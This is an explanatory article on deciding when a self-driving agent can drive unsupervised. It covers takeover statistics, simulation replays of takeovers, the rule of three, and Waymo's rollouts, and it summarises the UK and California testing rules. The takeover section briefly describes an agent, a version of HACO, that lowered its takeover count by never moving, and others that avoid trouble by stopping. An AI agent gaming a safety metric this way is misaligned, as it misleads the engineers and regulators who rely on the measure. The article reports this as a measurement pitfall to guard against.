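Whether a retrained agent can drive without a supervisor depends on the road. It may be ready to drive alone on dry suburban streets at 40 km/h and still need a supervisor at roundabouts.

### The order of the checks

The engineer should first specify which roads the agent may drive on, up to what speed, in what weather and at what hours. Regulators call this the operational design domain. The engineer should also set the highest acceptable rate of harmful events before testing begins, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a limit the agent has already met.

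The agent then drives alone in simulation on held-out layouts. If it crashes more often than the limit allows, the supervisor stays. If it passes, it drives the permitted roads under supervision, while the engineer logs every intervention and estimates what would have happened without the intervention. The engineer can use those estimates to calculate a rate of harm for the agent alone and compare it with the limit.

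If the rate is low enough, the engineer can start to reduce supervision. Doing this for one kind of road at a time is safer than letting the supervisor relax everywhere, because a person who has stopped watching but must still respond will respond late. On each road, the supervisor should be either fully on duty or unnecessary. The agent might first drive alone on a few slow streets in daylight, then on more streets, at higher speeds and at night. When the road layout, the software or the vehicle changes, the supervisor returns until the agent has passed the checks again.

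### Why takeovers per kilometre mislead

The number of takeovers per kilometre is easy to collect, but it can fall even when the agent has not improved. Suppose an agent needs a takeover every 50 km in the city and every 1,000 km on motorways. In a month with 8,000 km of city driving and 2,000 km of motorway driving, it needs 162 takeovers. If the distances are swapped the next month, it needs 48, a 70 per cent drop due entirely to the change in roads.

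The number of takeovers also depends on the supervisor. Suppose the agent makes ten dangerous errors in 10,000 km. A careful supervisor catches all ten and takes over another 30 times as a precaution, for a total of 40 takeovers. A complacent supervisor catches six, never takes over as a precaution, and the other four errors happen not to cause a crash. Judged by takeovers, the second drive looks almost seven times as good, although it was more dangerous.

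The agent can also lower the figure by not driving, like the version of HACO that never left its starting point. Another agent might drive but wait far too long at every junction, so the engineer also needs to check journey times and completed routes.

California collected takeover figures for years. In February 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published a report covering more than 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). The state dropped these reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had to count every time the autonomous mode was switched off, including routine and precautionary cases, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

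Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. The count of stuck cars is useful because it helps identify systems that avoid trouble by stopping.

Companies had asked for the new takeover measure, but on a narrow reading it excludes takeovers where the agent misjudges a gap in traffic while all its components work normally. Those may be the most important takeovers for a learning agent.

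### Replaying each takeover

A simulator can help separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were only precautions. The engineer recreates the scene just before the takeover, leaves the agent in control, and runs the scene many times with slightly different behaviour from other road users. The share of runs that end in a crash is an estimate of how likely a crash was without the takeover.

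Suppose the careful supervisor's 40 takeovers include 5 that lead to a crash in 60 per cent of runs, 10 that do so in 10 per cent, and 25 that never do. Nobody was hurt in the 10,000 km of supervised driving, but the expected number of crashes for the agent alone is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 4, or about one every 2,500 km. The 25 harmless takeovers add nothing to this estimate, so a cautious supervisor no longer makes the agent look worse.

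The estimate depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If real drivers would have braked later than the simulated ones, and the ten doubtful cases would have ended in a crash 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises from 4 to 6. Engineers can check whether the simulator reproduces what happened on stretches where nobody took over. But those stretches are mostly uneventful, so a good match is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in emergencies.

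Replays also leave out whatever the car did not record, such as the road beyond a hill crest where the supervisor braked early. The engineer can add a queue of stopped cars there to see whether the agent would have stopped, but has to guess how often such a queue would occur. If the supervisor failed to notice a danger, there is no takeover to replay, so the engineer should also search the rest of the log for near misses, such as a cyclist swerving out of the car's way.

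Regulators treat such simulations with some caution. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the April 2026 testing rules, requires companies to report system failures regardless of what would have happened next in simulation. This is sensible because a company that wants to remove its drivers has usually built the simulator itself.

### The rule of three

Even a perfect record only sets an upper limit on the rate of harmful events. Suppose these events happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After n kilometres without a harmful event, the highest rate compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

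If an agent drives 10,000 km without a harmful event, the upper limit on its rate of harmful events is 3/10,000 per km, or about one per 3,300 km. An agent with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, so the test rules out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, but it doesn't show that the rate is any lower. Showing that harmful events happen less than once per million kilometres takes 3 million km without one, which is 75,000 hours at 40 km/h, or 18,750 four-hour shifts. If one event occurs, the total distance required rises to about 4.7 million km.

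Three million supervised kilometres without a crash show only that the agent and the supervisor are safe together. To assess the agent alone, the calculation must count each takeover that prevented a crash as a harmful event, so its accuracy depends on judging correctly which takeovers did.

It also assumes that the agent stays the same. An updated agent may drive differently, so strictly the count should restart after each update. But repeated restarts give an unsafe agent more chances to pass by luck. Suppose engineers test ten successive versions for 10,000 km each, and every version causes a harmful event once per 3,300 km on average. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of completing its test without a harmful event, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. The engineers should therefore report every version tested, including those that failed.

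Engineers cannot drive 3 million km after every update, so they have to combine road driving with other evidence. They can repeat a dangerous encounter hundreds of times in simulation, or dozens of times on a closed track with a dummy. These tests produce much more evidence per kilometre, but only about dangers that someone thought to include.

### Why old kilometres say little about a new layout

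The rule of three applies only to the mix of roads on which the agent drove. Suppose an agent crashes at one roundabout in 50 and drives perfectly everywhere else. On a test route with one roundabout every 1,000 km, it would crash about once every 50,000 km. In 10,000 km it would pass ten roundabouts, with an 82 per cent chance of getting through all of them. If it then moved to a town with a roundabout every 2 km, it would crash about once every 100 km, because it would meet roundabouts 500 times as often, even though its driving had not changed.

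The engineer should therefore count encounters with each kind of layout as well as kilometres. An agent can make ten clean passes through a roundabout and still have a failure rate of about one in four. It takes about 300 clean passes to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. These passes should cover many different roundabouts, because an agent that has driven round the same one 300 times may have learned only that one.

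An agent that has encountered thousands of pedestrians elsewhere probably doesn't need to learn about them from scratch in each new city. But someone has to show which of its skills carry over, and the distance it has driven on old roads isn't evidence of that.

### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo opened service in many American cities in 2025 and 2026, and its announcements show that the first stage is mapping the streets. In May 2026 it was mapping Portland for a future service, according to Quartz (2026).

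Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the next stage. The company compares the cars' driving in the new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities, adjusts the software where necessary, and then checks the result on the road and in simulation. This resembles the procedure above, but Waymo doesn't say in the post how many kilometres of driving a city requires or what result would delay a launch, so outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are.

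Waymo also keeps a person in the car while it tests a new vehicle model. In 2026 it began driving the Hyundai Ioniq 5 autonomously with what it calls an "autonomous specialist" present. The same software may brake and steer differently in another car, so the precaution makes sense even on streets where the software has already been used.

Waymo's employees are the first to ride without anyone at the wheel. In Denver, they had been doing so for more than a month by late August 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The first members of the public followed in September, and *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) says Waymo will admit more people gradually.

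The later stages can pass quickly, as they did in other cities. Driverless operations in Miami started in November 2025, and Orlando received its first public riders on February 24, 2026. Both cities opened to everyone on April 15, according to Waymo's list of announcements. The company also limits which roads its cars use at first. KSAT (2026) reported that in San Antonio, Waymo began with invited riders on surface streets across more than 60 square miles and kept the cars off highways.

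Limiting rides to employees doesn't protect people outside the car. A pedestrian in Denver faced the same driverless car in August as in September. An employee in the back seat may report a bad manoeuvre, but can't brake in time to prevent it. For other road users, the big change comes when the person at the wheel leaves. After that, the company can reduce the risk only by limiting the number of cars, the roads, the speeds and the conditions.

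Conditions can also change after a launch. Waymo trained its software for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before entering Denver, according to Quartz (2026). Still, a clean record in Denver in September is weak evidence that the cars will drive safely in January, so Waymo should treat the first heavy snow there as a new condition. Waymo says that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which may be true of street layouts, but its recalls involved floods, closed lanes and school buses, which a car can encounter in almost any city.

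### What crash statistics can show about a new city

Waymo reported in November 2025 that its cars had 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers in the cities it served. This is the company's own figure, and it provided very little evidence about the five cities Waymo was just entering because it came from places where the cars were already driving.

Outside researchers can improve on such a figure by checking the crash reports and choosing a fairer comparison, such as human drivers on the same kinds of road at the same hours. But if a study pools all cities, a problem in a new one will barely change the result. Suppose a company has driven 170 million miles in its old cities, roughly the total Waymo has reported for its driverless cars, and 1 million in a new one. If the crash rate in the new city were ten times as high, the pooled rate would rise by only about 5 per cent.

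Reporting each city separately solves that problem but leaves very little data for each one. Suppose human drivers in a city cause one serious-injury crash per 5 million km, an invented figure. By the rule of three, a company would need 15 million km without such a crash to show that its cars do better. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 300 km a day, would take 500 days to cover that distance. Less serious collisions are more common, so the company could compare their rates sooner, but a car that rarely has scrapes in slow traffic can still enter a closed motorway lane at full speed.

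An independent study can therefore support a claim that an operator's cars have been safer than human drivers on the roads they have used, but not that they will be safer in a city they have just entered. The operator should collect evidence from its first months there, including near misses, and publish it separately.

### Testing rules in Britain and Northern Ireland

In the UK, a company needs no permit to test with a safety driver. The November 2023 version of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The driver may be outside the vehicle, but must watch the road and the system and be able to take over even if no alarm sounds. The code also says that companies should test software in simulation, then on a closed track or private road, before testing it on public roads. It recommends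 considering a second safety driver. The government revised the code in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers.

Testing without a safety driver falls under a separate scheme for England, Scotland and Wales. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and to do all the driving without anyone monitoring it. The company must support this with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Any simulation it used must be suitable for the purpose. Remote staff may only advise the car, so they can't brake as a supervisor would. The company must send a first report of a serious occurrence within 24 hours of learning about it.

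Regulations that came into force on May 15, 2026 require a company that carries passengers to have a further permit. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, notes that these permits are short at first and get longer as confidence grows. This is a good way to reduce supervision by regulators, since the operator has to make its case again with newer evidence.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the pilot scheme excludes Northern Ireland, which has its own highway code and road-safety legislation. Companies can still test there with a safety driver because the trial code covers the whole UK.

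### Testing rules in California

California requires a company to have a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, even with a test driver. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car, and be able to take over immediately. Before using public roads, the company must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operating domain as closely as feasible. Its training program must match test drivers' experience to the maturity of the system.

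A company must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver, on public roads throughout the intended operating domain, before it can apply for a permit to test without one. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that commercial service requires a further 50,000 miles of driverless testing. These figures are for light vehicles, and heavy vehicles need ten times as many miles. The company must also submit a safety case.

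A system that drives 50,000 miles without a harmful event could still average one every 16,700 miles, by the rule of three. That distance is therefore enough to reveal a bad system but not to show that one is safe, and much depends on how well the state examines the safety case.

Under the rules, a company that already has a permit for driverless testing still needs a new approval before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, or raises its top speed by more than 15 mph. It also needs one before it changes its operating hours, lifts a restriction such as one on weather, adds a vehicle model or changes the level of automation. Before applying, it must have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles with a test driver throughout the operating domain. There is no minimum for each kind of road layout, so those miles could include very few roundabouts.

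The state can also bring supervision back. It can require a test driver in the car under certain conditions, shrink the fleet, or remove areas, road types or weather from the permit. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company gets the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. Because Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, a clean record on city streets would be poor evidence for letting them back onto freeways compared with tests in many different work zones, first in simulation and then with a driver at the wheel.

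Software updates do not require a new approval for driverless testing, although an update caused Waymo's school-bus violations. Changes that other people make do not require one either, such as a city replacing a crossroads with a roundabout on a street where the cars already drive. Engineers have to watch for both kinds of change themselves and put the supervisor back before the car drives with the new software or on the changed street.
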